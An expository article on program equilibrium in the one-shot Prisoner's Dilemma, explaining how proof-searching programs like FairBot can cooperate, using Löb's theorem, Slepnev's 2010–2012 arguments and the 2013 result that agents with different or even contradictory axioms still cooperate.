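# Consistency assumptions in formal agents: must agents prove each other's axioms consistent before they can cooperate?

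## Background: programs that read each other's code, and why their axioms might matter

Program equilibrium is a topic in game theory. It concerns games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses a move after reading the other programs' source code. Some of these programs search for mathematical proofs about what the opponent will do. Proofs depend on axioms, and two people who write such programs independently may choose different ones. It then seems that neither program could rely on the other's proofs without first proving that the other's axioms are consistent, or free of contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that consistency proofs are hard to obtain.

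The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once between strangers. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player either cooperates by giving 3 to the other or defects by taking 1 for themselves, and cares only about their own total. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
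|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, from 3 to 4 against a cooperator and from 0 to 1 against a defector. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

Access to source code changes this, because a program can make its move depend on what kind of program it faces. Oesterheld sees the setting as a fairly literal model of cases where people hand decisions to software and publish the code. For example, a charity might release the program that allocates its donations so that other charities can adjust theirs to it.

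### Exact copies, simulations and proofs

The earliest programs for this game, described by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, compare the opponent's source code with their own, cooperate if the two are identical and defect otherwise. Howard wrote the program in BASIC and McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. The program reconstructs its own source text for the comparison by a technique called quining. Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and pointed out that two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching programs alone. If one player switches, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 3.

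This works very well as game theory. Similar programs can even sustain unequal bargains. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, they average 1.8 and 3.4 respectively, and both do better than the 1 they would each get from mutual defection.

If a program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the two programmers have to agree on the text beforehand, because even one extra space makes two programs different. "If the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" express the same policy, but two programs written in these two ways defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the exact-copy program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between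 incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to foresee every partner. Looser tests of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

Since an opponent's behaviour matters and the exact text of its code does not, the obvious next idea is to run its program and copy its move. But if both players do this, program A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer.

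People turned to proof search because a proof can establish what a program will do without running it. Oesterheld gives an easy example of a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of "if this program cooperates, the other one cooperates too". Against an exact copy of itself, the search succeeds at once because the two halves of the statement are equivalent. If the copy has different spacing, the proof is only slightly longer, since it must also show that spacing doesn't affect the output. FairBot, the agent that Barasz and colleagues study, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. This condition is simpler, but whether FairBot will cooperate is much less obvious.

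A real program can search only through proofs up to some length. Barasz and colleagues mostly consider agents that search all proofs, however long, and defect if none exists. This simplifies the logic, and they argue that versions with a large enough length limit behave the same.

### What a formal system can prove about programs

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical way to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. The list of axioms may be infinite as long as a computer can recognise its members. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers, has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus one induction axiom for every property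 that its language can express, which makes its list infinite. Each induction axiom states that if 0 has the property, and if the next number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

PA is about numbers, but it can also express facts about programs and proofs, because every formula, program and proof can be assigned a code number. The claim that a certain text is a proof of a certain formula then becomes a claim about two numbers, which a computer can check by calculation. For a formal system T and a statement φ, the notation □_T φ stands for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T. The subscript can be omitted when only one system is involved. The notation T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. This is a fact about T, whereas □_T φ is a sentence of arithmetic that a system may or may not be able to prove.

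If a program halts, PA can prove what it outputs. The proof is a record of the run that lists the machine's states in order, and PA can verify that each state follows from the one before. A successful search for a proof is a program that halts, so whenever T ⊢ φ, PA proves □_T φ. PA is not guaranteed to prove that a search fails, because a search that never finds anything runs forever and leaves no finished record to turn into a proof. This difference will matter for agents that search for proofs about each other.

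A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Write ⊥ for a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then an arithmetical statement, Con(T), which is short for ¬□_T ⊥, meaning that there is no proof of ⊥ in T. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system is worthless as a source of information. Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A sound system proves only true statements and is therefore consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods.

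### Löb's theorem

One might expect a strong system to prove, for every φ, that if φ has a proof in the system then φ is true. In symbols this is □φ → φ. It would amount to a certificate of the system's own reliability. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that nothing of the kind is available:

*Löb's theorem.* Let T be a formal system that contains PA. If T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

So T can prove "if φ is provable here, then φ" only in the cases where it proves φ anyway. The proof below follows *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, and uses three facts about the box:

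- P1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- P2: T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 is the fact about successful searches stated above. P2 holds because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ once χ is added as the last line. P3 is P1 proved inside T. The details of P3 fill about a dozen tedious pages, which the chapter leaves to the specialist literature.

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of quining. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, the lemma gives a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. The chapter compares the way Löb's proof uses the lemma to Curry's paradox, which appears to prove any claim, for instance that there is a Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then what it states holds,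 so there is a Santa Claus. We have now derived Santa Claus from the truth of S, which is exactly what S states. So S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Arithmetic escapes the paradox because it cannot express truth for its own sentences. It can express provability, though, and the hypothesis □φ → φ allows the step from the provability of φ to φ itself for one particular φ.

Suppose, then, that T ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence ψ that is equivalent in T to "if ψ is provable, then φ". T proves each of the following lines:

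1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one direction of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the hypothesis.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The argument uses only P1 to P3 and the diagonal lemma, which hold for every system that contains PA. It does not require T to be consistent, let alone sound.

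Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system containing PA proves its own consistency, follows quickly from Löb's theorem. Con(T) is the statement ¬□⊥, which is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves it, Löb's theorem with φ = ⊥ gives T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent. Gödel used a different argument, 24 years before Löb proved his theorem.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the theorem is about proofs inside one particular system. It does not rule out conclusive reasons for thinking that the system is consistent, and people have such reasons for many systems. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

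The theorem also provides the promised example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Take PA and add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. If the resulting system, PA+¬Con(PA), were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the new system is consistent, but it proves the false statement that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. It never proves this of any specific number. Oxford University Press's *The consistency of inconsistency claims* (2016) points out that the system also proves its own inconsistency, because a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in any larger system. Adding the true statement that the system is consistent therefore produces a contradiction.

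One can also extend PA in the opposite direction, by adding the true statement Con(PA). Barasz and colleagues call this system PA+1 and define a sequence of such extensions. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. Each system proves the consistency of all earlier systems but not its own. If PA is sound, so is every system in the sequence. PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA) contradict each other, although each is consistent on its own, so they are useful for testing how much two agents have to agree on.

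### Two systems cannot prove each other consistent

Suppose that agent A accepts proofs in a system T₁ and agent B accepts proofs in a system T₂, and that both systems contain PA. B cooperates if it finds a proof in T₂ that A cooperates, and A likewise looks for a proof in T₁ that B cooperates. Why should A give any weight to a proof in T₂? If T₂ is inconsistent, it proves that A cooperates and also that A defects, and B's finding a proof carries no information about A at all. The doubt goes back to the discussion under *AI cooperation in practice*, a post that Vladimir Slepnev published in 2010. Stated at full strength, it is that each agent must prove the other's axioms consistent before either can cooperate on the basis of proofs:

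T₁ ⊢ Con(T₂) and T₂ ⊢ Con(T₁).

No two consistent systems can satisfy this. To see why, assume both halves and consider what T₁ can prove.

1. T₂ ⊢ Con(T₁), by assumption. This proof is a finite text, and T₁ can check it. So T₁ ⊢ □_T₂ Con(T₁).
2. Suppose T₁ were inconsistent. Then a search for a contradiction in T₁ would halt, and T₂, which contains PA, would prove that it halts. T₁ can carry out this reasoning about T₂, so T₁ ⊢ ¬Con(T₁) → □_T₂ ¬Con(T₁).
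3. Lines 1 and 2 together give T₂ a proof of Con(T₁) and, on the supposition, a proof of its negation. So T₁ ⊢ ¬Con(T₁) → ¬Con(T₂).
4. Turned around, this is T₁ ⊢ Con(T₂) → Con(T₁).
5. T₁ ⊢ Con(T₂), by assumption.
6. Therefore T₁ ⊢ Con(T₁), and by Gödel's second theorem T₁ is inconsistent.

With the labels exchanged, the same argument shows that T₂ is inconsistent as well.

Logicians express this fact as an ordering. *LP=>* (2013), a paper on a non-classical logic, notes in passing that consistent theories of arithmetic form a partial order, with T below U whenever U proves T consistent. In a partial order, two different theories cannot each lie below the other. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, uses a slightly different order, in which S is at most as strong as T if a fixed base theory proves Con(T) → Con(S). In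 this order too, a consistent T that proves Con(S) is strictly stronger than S.

A weaker requirement would be that only the stronger agent prove the weaker one's axioms consistent. For the systems that mathematicians ordinarily use, such a proof is usually available. Hamkins notes that, given any two familiar axioms about very large infinite sets, generally one proves the other consistent. But he also constructs an arithmetical sentence η such that PA+η and PA+¬η are incomparable in strength. Both systems are consistent, and neither proves the other consistent, so two agents with these axiom systems could not meet even the weaker requirement.

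Giving both agents the same axioms does not help either. If T₁ and T₂ are both PA, then PA would have to prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. If the worry were right, no two agents with consistent axioms could cooperate by proof, even if they were exact twins. Yet Barasz and colleagues prove that FairBots cooperate with their twins and even with FairBots whose axioms contradict their own. So at least some agents can cooperate without proving each other's axioms consistent, and the mistake in the worry probably lies in how it uses the word "trust".

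### Three things that trust can mean

When A takes B's proofs into account, A might need to prove any of three quite different statements about them.

A may need to predict what B will do if B finds a proof. B's source code contains an instruction of the form "if the search finds a proof of φ in T₂, cooperate". A can read this instruction, so T₁ ⊢ □_T₂ φ → (B cooperates). T₁ can prove this without assuming anything about T₂, because B cooperates whenever its search finds a proof, even if φ is false or T₂ is inconsistent.

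A may instead need to predict that B's search will fail, which means proving ¬□_T₂ φ. Any such proof also establishes Con(T₂), because an inconsistent T₂ would prove every statement, including φ. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with DefectBot, the program that always defects. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it cannot prove that a search in PA for a proof that DefectBot *cooperates* will fail, because that would prove PA consistent. PA+1 can prove that the search fails, since a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent, and the extra axiom of PA+1 rules that out. PrudentBot, an agent from the same paper that also tests whether its opponent can be exploited, faces this requirement when its opponent is itself a proof searcher. Since two consistent systems cannot prove each other consistent, they also cannot each prove that some search in the other fails.

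Finally, A may need to accept B's theorems as true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a forum essay on agents that reason about other agents, defines this trust as a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. In symbols, A needs T₁ ⊢ □_T₂ φ → φ for every φ that it would accept because B has proved it. If T₁ and T₂ are the same system, Löb's theorem limits this to statements that A can prove without B's help. If the systems differ and A wants the guarantee for all statements, the guarantee must cover ⊥, and □_T₂ ⊥ → ⊥ is Con(T₂). General trust therefore requires at least a proof in T₁ that T₂ is consistent.

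It also requires more than that, as PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA) show. PA can prove Gödel's second theorem for itself, which says that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove Con(PA). PA+1 has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that PA does not prove Con(PA), which means that PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent. An agent that reasons from PA+1 can therefore prove both that the axioms of an opponent using PA+¬Con(PA) are consistent and that one of them, ¬Con(PA), is false.

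## 2010 to 2012: the first proof of cooperation, and the objection that A cannot know B's proof checker is correct

The discussion that raised this objection also contained most of the answer. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev posted two puzzles about programs that search for proofs. He said he had been studying the logic for only four days and asked readers to check his solutions. *AI cooperation in practice* drew a long argument in the comments, much of it about when a proof may assume that a proof checker is correct.

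### A program that searches for a proof about itself

The first puzzle has only one program, A, which has access to its own source code. A searches all proofs up to some enormous length. If it finds a proof that A returns 1, it returns 1. Otherwise, it returns 0. What does A return?

Either answer seems to fit the description, and several readers thought it would be 0. One reasoned that to find out what it returns, A must first find out what it returns, and so on until it reaches the limit. Slepnev replied that A mechanically checks a long list of texts and doesn't try to find anything out in this sense. The regress shows only that A will never find the proof that retraces its own run from the beginning, and a different proof may still be on the list.

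There is one. Let φ be the statement "A returns 1", and let T be the formal system whose proofs A checks. Slepnev's solution follows the proof of Löb's theorem almost line by line and adds length limits. Without the limits, it works like this:

1. A's code contains the instruction "if the search finds a proof of φ, return 1". T can prove what this instruction does, so T ⊢ □φ → φ.
2. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so T ⊢ φ. The self-referential sentence ψ in the theorem's proof here becomes "if ψ is provable, then A returns 1".
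3. The proof of φ is on A's list. A finds it and returns 1.

Slepnev ended his written solution with the condition that the proof checker proves only true statements, but the conclusion holds without it. Once a short enough proof of φ exists, A's search finds it and A returns 1, whatever else T proves. Even if T were inconsistent, A would return 1, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including φ. The search limit must be large enough for the whole argument to fit. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) later treated this requirement for agents with limited memory and speed.

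Logicians knew this puzzle in another form. A returns 1 exactly when there is a proof that it does, so φ is equivalent to the claim that φ is provable. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence of this kind is provable, and Löb's theorem showed that it is. One reader compared the puzzle to "this statement is true". We can call that statement true or false without contradiction, and nothing seems to settle which it is, but Löb's theorem settles the version that says "provable" instead of "true". Slepnev thought that understanding the proof of Henkin's sentence took a reader about 95 percent of the way to his own argument.

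Another reader tried to show that A returns 0. The reader argued that if there is a proof that A returns 1, then A returns 1, but this holds for every program because of what a proof is, so it is not specific to A and cannot be a reason for A to return 1. Slepnev answered that step 1 requires □φ → φ to be provable in T, not just true, and that T can prove it here only because of how A's code is written. For example, "if 2 = 3 is provable, then 2 = 3" is true as long as T is consistent, since 2 = 3 then has no proof. But by Löb's theorem, T cannot prove this statement unless it also proves 2 = 3.

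### Two programs with different proof systems

In the second puzzle, programs A and B can each read both programs' source code. A searches for a proof that A returns the same value as B. If it finds a proof, it returns 1, which stands for cooperating. Otherwise it returns 0. B does the same, but possibly with a different proof system and a different limit on proof length.

Slepnev meant this as a formal version of a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, had proposed: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, people could make the strategy work only between copies of the same program. Slepnev wanted it to work between programs with very different origins, such as a human-made AI and an extraterrestrial one.

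Slepnev's answer is that both programs return 1. The new idea, which he gave in the comments, is that if both programs prove that their outputs match, then the outputs do match, because each program returns 1 when it finds a proof. Each program's system can prove this from the two source codes. The written solution to *AI cooperation in practice* takes "provable" to mean "provable in both systems" and otherwise follows the proof of Löb's theorem, as in the first puzzle. Slepnev noted that both systems must be strong enough for that proof but need not be equivalent.

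### "If a proof is found" and "only if it is true"

Some readers thought this machinery was unnecessary. One argued that if A has gone through its whole list, found nothing and is about to return 0, then B cannot return 1, because B would then have a proof that the outputs match when they differ. The reader concluded that B also returns 0, so A has established that the outputs match and should return 1. The reader proposed adding a line to both programs to do this.

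Slepnev pointed out that a program with this extra line returns 1 against everybody. The reader defended the reasoning by arguing that A has B's source code, so A knows that B returns 1 only if the outputs match. Slepnev replied that A cannot know this because it "doesn't know B's proof checker is correct".

The objection that A cannot know B's proof checker is correct is about B's axioms. A can read the checker's code and prove that it applies the rules of B's formal system properly, but A cannot prove that the system's theorems are true. One participant noted that the details of the checker make no difference, because the formal system and the length limit already determine which texts count as proofs. The table shows what A can and cannot establish about B in the second puzzle by reading B's code.

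| Statement about B | Can A prove it from B's code? |
|---|---|
| If B finds a proof that the outputs match, B returns 1. | Yes. The code contains this instruction. |
| If B returns 1, B has found a proof that the outputs match. | Yes. The code has no other way to return 1. |
| If B finds a proof that the outputs match, they do match. | No. This depends on whether B's system proves only true statements. |
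| If B returns 1, the outputs match. | No. The code ties the 1 to a proof, not to the truth of what was proved. |

The reader's shortcut relies on the last statement. Slepnev's argument relies only on the first, which holds even if B's axioms are inconsistent, so he could accept the objection about B's checker and keep his result.

Once A has completed Slepnev's argument, it has proved that the outputs match, and the last two statements follow trivially. But the reader needed them as premises before A had proved anything. An agent that wants to accept another agent's theorems in general also needs such premises. People began working on that harder problem in 2013.

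The same distinction settled a side question about speed. Suppose A first tries some rules of thumb for finding proofs and falls back on the full search if they fail. Slepnev said B doesn't have to prove that these rules are reliable, only that they lead A either to return 1 or to go on to the full search. Either way, A still returns 1 if a proof exists within the limit.

### The program that always defects

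The rule "cooperate exactly when my move equals yours" is a natural but flawed way to write Yudkowsky's strategy, because no move satisfies it against DefectBot, which always returns 0. If you defect, the moves match and the rule requires cooperation, but if you cooperate, they differ and it requires defection. One reader expected Slepnev's program to freeze for this reason, but the program must return something because it has only finitely many texts to check and each check takes finite time.

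A returns 0 against DefectBot, and Slepnev gave a short proof. Suppose A returned 1. Then A would have found a proof that the two outputs match, but they don't, since DefectBot returns 0. A's system would therefore have proved something false, which is impossible if the system is sound.

This proof is only a few lines long, far shorter than A's limit allows, so the reader asked whether A would find it. If A did, it would have a proof that it returns 0, just as DefectBot does. The outputs would then provably match, and A would return 1, contrary to the proof. Slepnev replied that A cannot use this proof, although we can. The proof assumes that A's own system is sound, and the system cannot prove its own soundness. Assuming consistency would be enough, because a system that proved the outputs equal could also prove, from the record of A's run, that A had returned 1 and DefectBot 0. But by Gödel's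 second theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency either.

So A cannot certify a checker that uses its own axioms any more than one that uses foreign axioms. One reader asked Slepnev to move this exchange and the remark about B's checker into the post, because they helped an inexperienced reader see the real issues.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem helps explain why A avoids paradox against DefectBot. DefectBot always returns 0, so "the outputs match" means "A returns 0". A returns 1 exactly when it finds a proof that the outputs match, so it returns 0 exactly when it finds no proof that it returns 0. Without the length limit, "A returns 0" is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability, like the sentence Gödel used in 1931 to prove his theorem. If the system is consistent, such a sentence is true but the system doesn't prove it. With the limit, a complete record of A's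 failed search does prove that A returns 0, but Slepnev expected any such proof to be far too long for A to reach.

Against CooperateBot, which always returns 1, "the outputs match" means "A returns 1". This is the first puzzle again, so A cooperates. With the earlier payoffs, A gets 3 but could have got 4 by defecting.

### Proofs that assume consistency without saying so

In the thread, Slepnev remarked that a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates regardless. One participant proposed a program that would do so. It searches for proofs of the possible outcomes, starting with the best for A. It first looks for a proof that A defects and B cooperates, and defects if it finds one. Otherwise, it looks for a proof that both cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one.

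The earlier argument from Löb's theorem has a gap when applied to this program. To use the theorem, A must show that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both do cooperate. But the program starts its second search only if the first one fails, so A would have to rule out a proof that A defects and B cooperates. No system can prove that it doesn't prove something without proving itself consistent. Another participant spotted the gap, and the program's proposer agreed that it was real.

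The thread produced two possible repairs. One was to give the first search a much shorter limit than the second. A short search covers only finitely many proofs, so a complete record of it proves that it failed, and that record could fit within the second search's limit. The other was to run the second search in a system that has the failure of the first as an extra axiom. Both repairs let the second search use the fact that the first failed. Mutual cooperation in Slepnev's original puzzle doesn't require this.

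The same gap appears in a question about the first puzzle. The program in Slepnev's written solution looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev's argument shows that it returns 1. The question is why a parallel argument doesn't show that it returns 2. That argument would need "if there is a proof that the program returns 2, it returns 2", which the code guarantees only if there is no proof that the program returns 1. A proof that it returns 2 rules out a proof that it returns 1 only if the proof system is consistent. The value 1 doesn't have this problem because the program looks for that proof first. Slepnev's original idea was a program that returns whichever number it first proves that it returns. He didn't know what that program would do and suspected that the answer might depend on details of the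 proof checker.

One reader thought that the diagonal lemma alone could prove anything, for instance that 2 = 3. The reader's argument used a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then 2 = 3". If ψ were false, then ψ would be provable and 2 = 3 would be false. But a false sentence cannot be provable, so ψ must be true. The reader concluded that this reasoning proves ψ, so ψ is provable, and therefore 2 = 3.

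The mistake is in the claim that a sentence cannot be both false and provable. We may believe this about T, but T cannot prove it in this case, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The reader's reasoning shows that ψ is true if T is consistent. It isn't a proof *in T*, so it doesn't make ψ provable in the sense used in ψ, and the last step fails. Slepnev called this a very common mistake. His own argument also uses a sentence of this form, with "A returns 1" in place of "2 = 3", but there the missing premise comes from A's code.

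Another flawed argument, from a comment on the second puzzle, is that both programs must return 1 because no other result is consistent. If either returned 0, the argument goes, both would, so their outputs would match and both should have returned 1. The first step again assumes that a program which returns 1 has proved something true. The second step confuses truth with provability. If both programs return 0, their outputs do match, but neither program necessarily has a proof of this, and without one it does not return 1.

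### The 2012 reformulation

Two years later Slepnev started to write up the result for an academic paper and had trouble defining a "minor change" to a program's text. The advantage over programs that recognise only exact copies was supposed to be that cooperation survives such changes. But if a minor change is any change that preserves the program's behaviour towards every opponent, then exact-copy programs survive minor changes too, by definition.

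He solved this by describing a whole set of programs that cooperate with each other, without saying anything about how they are written. Let A(B) be the move that program A makes against program B, with C for cooperate and D for defect. Fix a formal system T that includes PA and a computable function F, which will supply the length limit. For each number N, the set Coop(N) contains every program A that meets two conditions:

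1. For every program B, if A(B) = C, then B(A) = C.
2. T can prove the following statement in at most N symbols: "For every program B, if T proves A(B) = B(A) in at most F(N) symbols, then A(B) = C."

Condition 1 is that A is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Condition 2 is that A cooperates if there is a short enough proof that the moves match. These correspond to the two claims that readers had conflated in 2010. Slepnev's definition requires a proof of condition 2 in T, but condition 1 only has to be true.

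*Theorem 2.1.* If N is large enough, Coop(N) is not empty.

The proof gives an example, essentially the program from the second puzzle. A searches all proofs in T of up to F(N) symbols for a proof that A(B) = B(A), cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. If A cooperates, it has found such a proof. Slepnev assumes that T is sound, so the moves are equal and B cooperates too, which gives condition 1. Proving condition 2 in T only requires inspecting A's code. Slepnev argued that the length of this proof depends on the number of symbols needed to write N, which grows much more slowly than N, so the proof is short enough when N is large.

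*Theorem 2.2.* If A and B are both in Coop(N), they cooperate with each other, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof that they cooperate goes as follows:

1. T has a short proof of the statement in condition 2 for A and another for B. Together they show that if T proves A(B) = B(A) in at most F(N) symbols, then both programs cooperate.
2. A proof that both cooperate also shows that their moves are equal. So T proves "if T proves within the limit that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
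3. This is the premise of Löb's theorem in a version for proofs of limited length. Slepnev chooses F so that the limit is as large as that version requires. It follows that T proves that both programs cooperate.
4. T is sound, so they do.

For the equilibrium, the second player must be unable to do better against A with another program B′. The only outcome that player prefers to mutual cooperation is defecting while A cooperates, and condition 1 rules this out.

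Slepnev noted that Coop(N) contains other implementations of the same algorithm, programs with a slightly higher length limit, and programs that use stronger theories than T. Let T be PA, for example, and consider a program that searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Every proof in PA is also a proof in PA+1, and PA can prove this. So PA can prove that if PA proves the moves equal, this program will find a proof and cooperate, which is condition 2. Condition 1 holds if PA+1 is sound, which it is if PA is. With N large enough, a program that uses PA and a program that uses PA+1 therefore cooperate, even though PA cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent.

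All the reasoning about both programs takes place in T, a *shared base system*. Each program's own system proves everything that T proves, and T can prove this. The two programmers no longer need to agree on a text, but their programs still have to fit the same T and N. A program might not belong to the set if it accepts only the proofs of a much weaker system or stops searching well before F(N) symbols.

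Slepnev's argument doesn't cover contradictory axioms either. PA+1 and PA+¬Con(PA) both extend PA, so programs that use them can both meet condition 2 with PA as T. Slepnev derived condition 1 from soundness, though, and two systems that contradict each other cannot both be sound, so his argument doesn't place both programs in Coop(N). But the four steps that lead to mutual cooperation don't use condition 1. They require only that T be sound, which suggests that the two programs would cooperate anyway, and that the soundness of a program's own axioms matters for its protection against defectors.

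## 2013: FairBots with different and even contradictory axioms still cooperate

At an April 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out a general theory of agents that search for proofs about each other. They posted a draft that year and a revised version in January 2014. Their simplest agent is FairBot, and they remarked that two FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other.

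Slepnev's program of 2010 searched for a proof that both players make the same move. FairBot looks only at the opponent's move. Against an opponent X, it follows this rule:

> If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA has a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. If PA is consistent, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot.

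The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots play each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what two FairBots with a limit on proof length would do. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95 percent predicted that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect.

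Both FairBots cooperate. If they are exact copies, the argument is the same as in Slepnev's first puzzle, with "FairBot cooperates with its copy" in place of "A returns 1". Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev. They call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two agents are the same, and give a second proof that treats them as different programs. That proof also works for two different formal systems, which they mention without writing out the details.

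### The derivation for two systems

Let A mean that agent 1 cooperates with agent 2, and B that agent 2 cooperates with agent 1. Agent 1 cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of B in a system T₁, and agent 2 cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of A in a system T₂.

The derivation takes place in a shared base system S, which must meet three conditions:

- S contains PA, so it can prove what the two programs do when their searches succeed, and Löb's theorem applies to it.
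- Every theorem of S is also a theorem of T₁ and of T₂.
- S can itself prove this inclusion. For every statement φ, S ⊢ □_S φ → □_T₁ φ and S ⊢ □_S φ → □_T₂ φ.

S then proves each of the following lines:

1. □_T₁ B → A, from agent 1's code.
2. □_T₂ A → B, from agent 2's code.
3. □_S (A ∧ B) → □_S A ∧ □_S B, because a proof of "A and B" needs only one more line to become a proof of either half.
4. □_S B → □_T₁ B, because T₁ proves whatever S proves.
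5. □_S A → □_T₂ A, because T₂ proves whatever S proves.
6. □_S (A ∧ B) → □_T₁ B ∧ □_T₂ A, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □_S (A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from lines 1, 2 and 6.
8. A ∧ B, from line 7 by Löb's theorem.

So S proves that both agents cooperate. Every theorem of S is also a theorem of T₁ and T₂, so T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A. Agent 1's search eventually finds a proof of B and agent 2's finds a proof of A, so both cooperate.

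None of this uses Con(S), Con(T₁) or Con(T₂). Lines 1 and 2 describe only what each program does if its search succeeds, and this follows from the code whether or not the statement the program proves is true. The last step of Slepnev's 2012 argument relied on the shared system being sound. FairBots don't need that assumption either, because they act on the proofs they find, and the inclusion guarantees that those proofs exist.

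The derivation holds even if T₂ is inconsistent. Agent 2 then finds a proof of every statement and cooperates with everyone. PA can prove this by checking T₂'s proof of a contradiction, so agent 1 finds a proof that agent 2 cooperates, and agent 1 cooperates too.

The two programmers don't have to agree on S, and neither program has to mention it. Agent 1 only has to find a proof in its own system, and S guarantees that there is one. It never has to accept a statement just because T₂ proves it.

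*Intuitive cooperation*, a forum post from 2014, retells the argument as a story about two players, Alice and Bob, who both consult an adviser, Shady. Each will cooperate if Shady says the other will. Shady sees from their plans that if he says both will cooperate, both will, so he says it. Alice thinks it was lucky that they had the same adviser. Her father replies that two advisers would work just as well, as long as both know a little arithmetic, even if they disagree about the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory.

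If T₁ and T₂ are both PA, then S can also be PA. Lines 4 and 5 then become trivial, leaving the second proof of Barasz and colleagues. If one system extends the other, as PA+1 extends PA, the smaller one can serve as S.

### PA+¬Con(PA) against PA+1

LaVictoire and colleagues kept the most extreme example in the shorter workshop version of the paper. Agent 1 reasons from PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and agent 2 reasons from PA+1, which adds the true axiom that PA is consistent.

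PA can serve as S. Each agent's axioms are those of PA plus one more, so each agent's proof checker accepts every proof in PA, and PA can prove this from the checkers' definitions. PA can also prove line 1, which is now "if PA+¬Con(PA) proves that agent 2 cooperates, then agent 1 cooperates", and line 2, which is now "if PA+1 proves that agent 1 cooperates, then agent 2 cooperates". The other lines follow as before, and PA proves that both agents cooperate.

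This proof uses neither of the extra axioms. Both agents can find it, both cooperate, and each gets 3.

The original worry was that each agent must prove the other's axioms consistent. These agents cooperate even though agent 1 can prove that agent 2's axioms are *inconsistent*. Agent 1's extra axiom states that PA is inconsistent, which implies that agent 2's system, PA+1, is inconsistent too, since it contains PA.

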